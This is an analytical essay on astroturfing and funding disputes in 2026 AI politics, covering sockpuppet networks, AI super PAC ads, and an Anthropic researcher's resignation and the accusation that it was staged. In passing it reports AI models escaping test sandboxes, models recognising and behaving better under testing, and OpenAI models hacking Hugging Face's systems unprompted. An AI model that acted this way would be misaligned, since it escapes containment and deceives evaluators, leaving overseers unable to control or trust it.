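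Six days earlier, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang* had described a case more like that of Mary Murphy in the crop dispute, but on a larger scale. Johnston identified more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They claimed to be day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. X listed about 80 per cent of them as based in the United States but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly against export controls. When the Financial Times published a damaging report about Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six accounts defended him in almost the same words.

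Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The same accounts supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests a business with several clients. None of this shows that Nvidia was one of them, and others who profit from chip exports would have had the same motive.

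The accounts often replied directly to people who make or influence policy. They replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours export controls, and called the chairman of the House committee on China and his colleagues "peabrains". The replies could mislead other readers about how many Americans disagreed with McGuire, even if they were unlikely to change his mind. Zerback and Töpfl found that a few forged comments were enough to shift people's sense of public opinion. Johnston did not report how many people saw or believed the replies.

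### Who pays the watchdog?

Johnston or his colleagues at the Midas Project worked on nearly all of these exposures, so it is fair to ask who funds them. Johnston does not say in his article on Acutus, and the commenter who thought the site inconsequential also complained that Model Republic should tell readers where its money comes from. The complaint is reasonable because an organisation that criticises others for hidden funding has a particularly strong reason to publish its own.

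Any bias among the investigators would matter more for some claims than for others. Anyone could open the Acutus site's code or follow an influencer's link to see where it led, and Leading the Future confirmed part of the Acutus story. Readers have to rely more on the investigators' judgement about the two X accounts and about which campaigns were worth investigating. A watchdog funded by people worried about AI might look harder at the industry than at its opponents. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article about that September's attacks on AI's critics, Johnston (2026) concedes that many groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism.

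In the April article, Johnston also mentioned accusations that OpenAI had quietly astroturfed a children's safety coalition to make its policies look more credible. These accusations concern OpenAI's own conduct, so its statement about outside groups doesn't answer them. But Johnston gave them only one sentence and no details, which is too little to show what the company paid for or what the coalition's members knew.

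### Candidates and legislators

The best-known target of Leading the Future's election spending was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-sponsored a law on AI and was running for Congress. According to Piper, he gained support after the group attacked him. Voters may have disliked AI investors spending so much against one candidate, or the attacks may have made him better known. Because the super PAC campaigned against him openly, his rise is weak evidence of how voters respond to fake reporters or accounts.

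Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of hostility from both parties. Their advertisements did not always mention what their funders wanted. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found opposite messages for different audiences. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The sponsor of the Utah advertisement was public, but its name, Think Big, did not mention AI.

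The Tech Oversight Project tried to make the exposures politically damaging for politicians. After the report on the two accounts, it wrote in its newsletter that candidates should be ready to explain why they accepted endorsements from a group that mocked their colleagues with pictures of disabled people. It is hard to tell whether any candidate refused the money for that reason. The super PACs already had reason to change course, since voters disliked AI itself.

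Legislators continued to regulate AI. In June both houses of New York's legislature unanimously passed a bill, sponsored in the Assembly by Bores, to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm in children or simulating relationships with them. They voted the week before the Tech Oversight Project reported on John Doomer, so the report could not have influenced the vote. The bill also addressed a different concern from the catastrophe that the account claimed to fear.

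At about the same time, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, published a poll of two congressional districts whose representatives had drafted a bill to override state AI laws. Majorities in both districts said they would be less willing to support a candidate who endorsed such proposals. The group had an interest in that result. The questions it described were about policy, so they did not measure whether voters would also turn against a candidate over a supporter's fake accounts.

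## The Coxon resignation and the charge that AI safety activism is bought

Jacob Coxon, unlike "John Doomer", is a real person whose colleagues could confirm where he had worked. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and quitting the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The post had more than 100 million views within days. Coxon also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting people to doubt him.

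Within about two weeks, critics were accusing Coxon of something close to staged activism. Those who made the most detailed accusations said that an organised movement had helped plan and publicise his exit, while the public took it for one worried engineer's decision. They did not claim that he was acting or that he had never worked on AI. If they are right, his warning resembles the 1999 demonstration by church members, which may have been sincere but which Monsanto secretly helped pay for.

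### What he said and how far it travelled

As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not say it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

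In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he expected competitive pressure to lead it to do so. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He added that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them, which matters because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested.

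PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described Coxon as echoing concerns that people inside and outside the industry had already raised. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million. Lichtenberg (2026), who collected these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate far better known than Coxon, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

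Coxon put the difference down to timing, pointing to a recent run of incidents in which AI models had broken out of sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already disliked them. He also uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his being right.

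The figures also make it unlikely that planning alone explains the response. Anyone who wanted to publicise a safety resignation in September would also have wanted to in February, when Sharma's post got roughly one-hundredth as many views. Publicists can arrange interviews and attract reporters, but if they could reliably produce 100 million views, the earlier warnings would have had them too.

### What he gave up by leaving

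The theory that Coxon was marketing Anthropic starts from the reasonable observation that warning that a company's product might end humanity also implies the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could interest investors. But Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares outright, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

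That is a good answer to the charge that he did it for Anthropic's share price, but he could have benefited in other ways. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might rise in value if the whole industry looked more powerful, although he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness in front of an enormous audience. He may also have gained professionally. In later interviews, he praised "AI 2027", a fictional forecast of how AI might escape control, and said he might write similar independent commentary or work for an auditing body. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* remarked that he had more choices than a week earlier.

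Coxon's decision to give up shares is evidence that he was sincere, because people who fake a belief usually avoid losing money over it. It is much weaker evidence that he was correct, and it has no bearing on the accusation that he acted out of ideology, since a committed activist would give up the money too.

### The publicist

Pirate Wires made the most specific accusation in a post on X on 24 September. The technology news site's founder, Mike Solana, has worked for an investment firm with stakes in AI companies. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation, but Pirate Wires said unnamed sources had told it that DEY, a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety figures, was booking his interviews. One source, whom the site described as having direct knowledge, said DEY had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of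 halting advanced AI, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The post, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, included no response from Coxon or DEY.

The accusation contains two claims, one more serious than the other. If DEY started booking interviews for Coxon after 8 September, the explanation could be innocent, since an unknown researcher who suddenly has a hundred million viewers will need help with press requests. His denial might even have been true when he made it. If the firm was working for him before he posted, the denial was false, and readers should trust him less about his own dealings.

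The booking for Soares is the better evidence of planning, because it suggests that the firm knew the date. But it doesn't establish that Coxon was the firm's client. A publicist working for Soares could have heard about the resignation from Soares or from others who knew. The Wall Street Journal knew, since Coxon had given it an exclusive before he posted. Gizmodo reported the exclusive within about a day, so this part of the planning was never much of a secret.

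Nathan Lambert, who builds and studies language models, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the affair was probably "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign. He suspected that Coxon had told advocacy groups about the post in group chats, perhaps on the morning he published it, and asked them to share it, which Lambert considers normal practice. Joe Rogan's podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind "AI 2027", came out the same day and made everything look more organised. Lambert doubts there was a grand plan mainly because nobody involved seems to have known the post would spread so far.

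Lambert was guessing about the chats, and Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources. A dated contract or an invoice showing who paid the firm would settle most of the question. Without either, it is too early to judge Coxon with confidence.

### The scholarship

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build machines with general intelligence, made a different accusation against Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt" and praises his technical ability, but disputes the story the public heard, in which a programmer became frightened by his work. In Goertzel's view, Coxon was already frightened when he went to work for the companies, and then picked his moment to leave.

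Goertzel's evidence comes from Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics. Goertzel says the college has reportedly taken money from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and often settle on preventing an AI catastrophe. In 2022 Coxon supposedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. That figure came from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, and Goertzel calls it "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

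Even if all of this is true, a scholarship four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone paid for the resignation. It is stronger evidence that Coxon held these views before he worked at an AI company, which does affect how much his resignation should persuade people.

A resignation is stronger evidence of danger when the researcher joined the company with no opinion about the danger than when they arrived already alarmed. An example with invented numbers, again starting from a 0.30 probability that the danger is real, illustrates the size of the difference. Researchers who join with no opinion might resign in alarm in 20 per cent of the cases where the technology is dangerous and 2 per cent of those where it is not. Out of 1,000 cases, that makes 60 justified resignations and 14 unjustified ones, so a resignation should raise belief in the danger from 0.30 to about 0.81. Researchers who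 arrive already alarmed might resign in 30 per cent of the dangerous cases and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 90 justified resignations and 140 unjustified ones, so a resignation should raise belief only to about 0.39.

So someone who took Coxon for a convert, then learned that he had long held his views, could reasonably lose most of the alarm his resignation had caused, but would have no reason to end up less worried than they were on 7 September. Coxon also falls somewhere between the two imaginary researchers, because he worked in the industry for about three years before deciding he could not go on.

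Goertzel goes further and links Coxon's career to the strategy of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement that has long advised bright young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. Coxon's career fits that advice, but so would the career of anyone who worried about AI and was good at mathematics. Goertzel offers no evidence that somebody directed Coxon's career.

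### How experts answered the warning itself

Coxon's most quoted claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Because the claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, they could check it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other Anthropic safety researchers, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

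The dispute over DEY and the scholarship does not affect this confirmation. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he told the public that the company lacked a plan for its most serious problem. Employees seldom say such things to benefit their company, although an investor might see even this statement as flattering to Anthropic.

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate, so others cannot check its accuracy by repeating a calculation. Three Anthropic researchers who agree do not count as three independent opinions, because they share an office, a reading list and probably some of their reasons for joining. Lambert writes in Interconnects that people at the leading companies, and at Anthropic especially, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, though he accepts that many of them sincerely hold views like Coxon's.

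Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, for reasons that concern AI rather than Anthropic's culture. The usual argument for a sudden catastrophe is that AI already does much of the work of building AI, is superhuman at some tasks such as mathematics, and will therefore improve itself until people can no longer monitor it. Lambert replies that models remain weak at intuition and creativity, that people must still decide how companies use their computing power, and that nobody has yet seen efficiency gains compound as the argument predicts. He does worry about cyberattacks on infrastructure and about biological weapons.

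A reader of the newsletter challenged Lambert on the evidence. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, without anyone instructing them to. The reader thought this showed that developers could lose control of current AI, before any runaway improvement. Lambert concedes that OpenAI did not know about some of the hacking for weeks. He and the reader disagree mainly about whether such failures will stay small enough to fix.

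Lambert discloses an interest of his own. He supports open models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and he fears that a serious incident would lead governments to restrict them. Readers can allow for that, as they can for Hubinger's job, and then consider the arguments.

After Coxon's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He and two other company heads, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed developing ways to "pace" the most advanced AI as it begins to contribute to its own development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for this purpose. A company can support pacing and still race, which was roughly Coxon's complaint, but the letter makes it hard to claim that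 he invented his colleagues' unease.

Others in the industry showed no such unease. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had greeted a new OpenAI model by posting "AGI has arrived", referring to AI that is more capable than humans. The Trump administration had just won support from the Group of 20 for guidelines that favoured light regulation.

### Two theories about the money

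Even before Coxon resigned, critics suspected that someone was paying to spread fear of AI. The suspicion takes two forms, which critics often mix. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. On this theory, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing laws that large companies can afford to obey and small ones cannot. In Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", the activists would be the Baptists, who support a rule on moral grounds, and Anthropic the bootlegger, who profits from it.

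The second theory, Goertzel's, is that the money comes from philanthropists who want AI companies to slow down. Coxon's post fits the first theory badly, because a company that spreads fear to win favourable rules would hardly want a former employee to tell a hundred million people that it was acting irresponsibly. The post fits the second theory well enough, but it would also fit a sincere resignation.

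Both theories involve Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic and funds the philanthropy that is the largest source of money for effective altruism and its work on AI. He could therefore lose money from the laws his grantees ask for if they slow Anthropic, or gain if they hold back its smaller competitors. Readers of work he funds have good reason to want to know this.

Much of the money behind AI safety activism is easy to see. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that received $10 million from Musk in 2015, has run an $8 million campaign to recruit ordinary people to its cause. Edward Walker pointed out that effective organising needs money, so the campaign's large budget does not make it astroturfing unless the institute hides its role.

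Some support is harder for the audience to see. In August Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, that a nonprofit with an Anthropic investor among its backers was paying for AI reporters at major news organisations. Some of those organisations, including Time and The Verge, were not telling their readers. Fox was able to discover the arrangement, just as anyone who followed the trail from one website to the next could discover British American Tobacco's link to the World Vapers' Alliance, but few readers of a news article will do that. Publishers could easily disclose the funding in a line at the foot of each article, and critics have a fair complaint when they don't.

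The complaint gives readers a reason to ask which stories those reporters chose and which they passed over, because a funder is more likely to influence that choice than to lead reporters to invent facts. But it doesn't apply to Hubinger's statement, which he posted himself.

Common funding should also change how much weight people give to the number of groups making a claim, as a shared source should have done for the whale claim. If one foundation supports eight of ten organisations that warn about AI, and chose them because they already agreed with it, the ten warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. The same applies to the other side, where a few investors supply much of the money for Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm. An official who adjusts for shared funding on only one side will end up with a biased view, even if each adjustment is justified.

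### Ten thousand posts against safety advocates

For a September article in Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was promoting the accusation that concern about AI is bought. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine categories of attack and charted how often each appeared. The categories included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, and criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

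All nine had circulated before, but each rose sharply immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably prompted the interest in METR. He traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts, including people tied to Leading the Future, to Innovation Council Action and to another anti-regulation group called Alliance for the Future, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the hosts of the All-In podcast. He also named heavy posters with no known ties to the industry, among them Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the fears as the industry's own hype.

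The study is good evidence that many of the loudest critics had money or political allies at stake, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. A hundred million people had just seen a post that threatened these critics' interests, and the critics would all have started writing about it that week whether or not anyone organised them. Johnston's earlier study of the influencers who attacked a bill on chip exports had stronger evidence of coordination, because two of them had made the same typing error. Unlike a rise in criticism, shared errors, identical wording or records of payment can show that critics were coordinating rather than reacting independently.

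His way of choosing accounts also limits what he can conclude about their share of the backlash. He started with accounts that were promoting the accusation, then looked at who owned them. Investors, podcast hosts and political operatives post often and have large followings, so a search for the most active critics will find plenty of them even if most people who doubted Coxon had no ties to the industry. To learn what proportion of the doubters were insiders, he would have needed a random sample of all sceptical posts. Readers would also want to know how often the AI tools misclassified posts.

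Most of the accounts Johnston names posted openly. Anyone can find out that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, so its partners' criticism of AI safety is ordinary lobbying, not astroturfing. Johnston also mentions "tabloid pieces that look as if they may have been planted", which would matter more if he could show who planted them.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute, because the people he was studying oppose the Midas Project. He argues that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Even if he is right, that would not show whether AI is dangerous.

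### From the messengers to the "hoax"

The accusation soon spread beyond social media. On 13 September, the Fox News opinion column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (Kurtz, 2026) described a flood of doomsday coverage and reported that the White House and critics of the technology industry were questioning the motives behind it. The White House shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

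The word "hoax" takes the accusation much further than Goertzel or Pirate Wires did. Pirate Wires claimed that a publicist had helped a frightened man get on television, whereas "hoax" implies that there was nothing to fear. Each step from the first claim to the second commits the genetic fallacy, and someone could follow the whole argument without considering any claim about AI.

In *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, written for Fox News, Graham (2026) compared the warnings about AI to earlier ones about global warming, which he also regards as panic. Someone who accepts the comparison will distrust the AI warnings because of the older dispute over climate change, even if no one has exposed staged activism in either debate. The experiments on front groups covered one campaign at a time, so they were not designed to detect this kind of spillover.

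When the journalist Taylor Lorenz described his post as "doomer posting", Coxon told Time that the word was "kind of insane", because people need only look at what the companies' chief executives have said. This is a sensible reply to the charge that he belongs to a fringe, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the chief executives are exaggerating too.

### What pollsters asked

Americans were worried about AI long before September. In June 2025, half the adults in a Pew Research Center survey said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Quinnipiac University polling found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI's threat to human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

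The two Quinnipiac figures, 73 and 74 per cent, add up to 147, so at least 47 per cent of respondents must have both worried about AI and distrusted the companies' leaders. This means at least 63 per cent of those who distrusted the leaders were also worried, so distrust of the industry doesn't prevent people from fearing its products.

Distrust of AI executives may even increase fear of the technology. Someone who thinks Altman or Amodei is dishonest might worry less, concluding that they are exaggerating the danger to attract investors, or worry more, concluding that their companies will cut corners and hide mistakes. The Quinnipiac figures suggest that many people reason in the second way, or at least that the first thought reassures few people. Coxon's message depended on the second conclusion, since he complained that the companies could not be trusted with what they were building.

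Pirate Wires and Goertzel, though, accused researchers who resign, the nonprofits that support them and the donors behind the nonprofits, rather than those executives. The polls covered survival and company leaders but not the motives of the people accused. A pollster could test the effect of such accusations by asking a sample how worried they are about AI, after telling half of them that a publicist for safety groups had booked Coxon's interviews. New Jersey's pollsters used much the same method to test the effect of mentioning dead whales.

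Other surveys from 2026 show public attention to AI but do not measure fear of extinction separately. According to Johnston, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week after the resignation than in the whole previous year. That rise does not measure agreement, since people who were furious about the coverage would also have told a pollster that AI mattered. Lichtenberg cites a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. Surveys by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov found at least 71 per cent opposed to a data centre in their own area. People could hold all of these opinions without taking the risk of extinction seriously.

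These results suggest that many people are concerned about AI and also have a low opinion of the industry. They can't show whether that concern survived the September accusations. Testing that would require asking comparable people the same questions before the resignation, just after it, and again after Pirate Wires and Trump had spoken. The accusations would be most likely to change opinions based on the resignation, and should barely affect those people already held in 2025.

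The damage is most likely to show up as a split between the parties. In the first 48 hours Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lambert feared in Interconnects that the episode would push people to the extremes, with enthusiasts for fast progress dismissing all safety work as the delusion of "doomers" and little room left for people who worry about cyberattacks but not extinction. Opinion on offshore wind in New Jersey split by party in much this way. The national average could stay above 70 per cent for some time while a similar split began, so pollsters will need to publish the answers by party.
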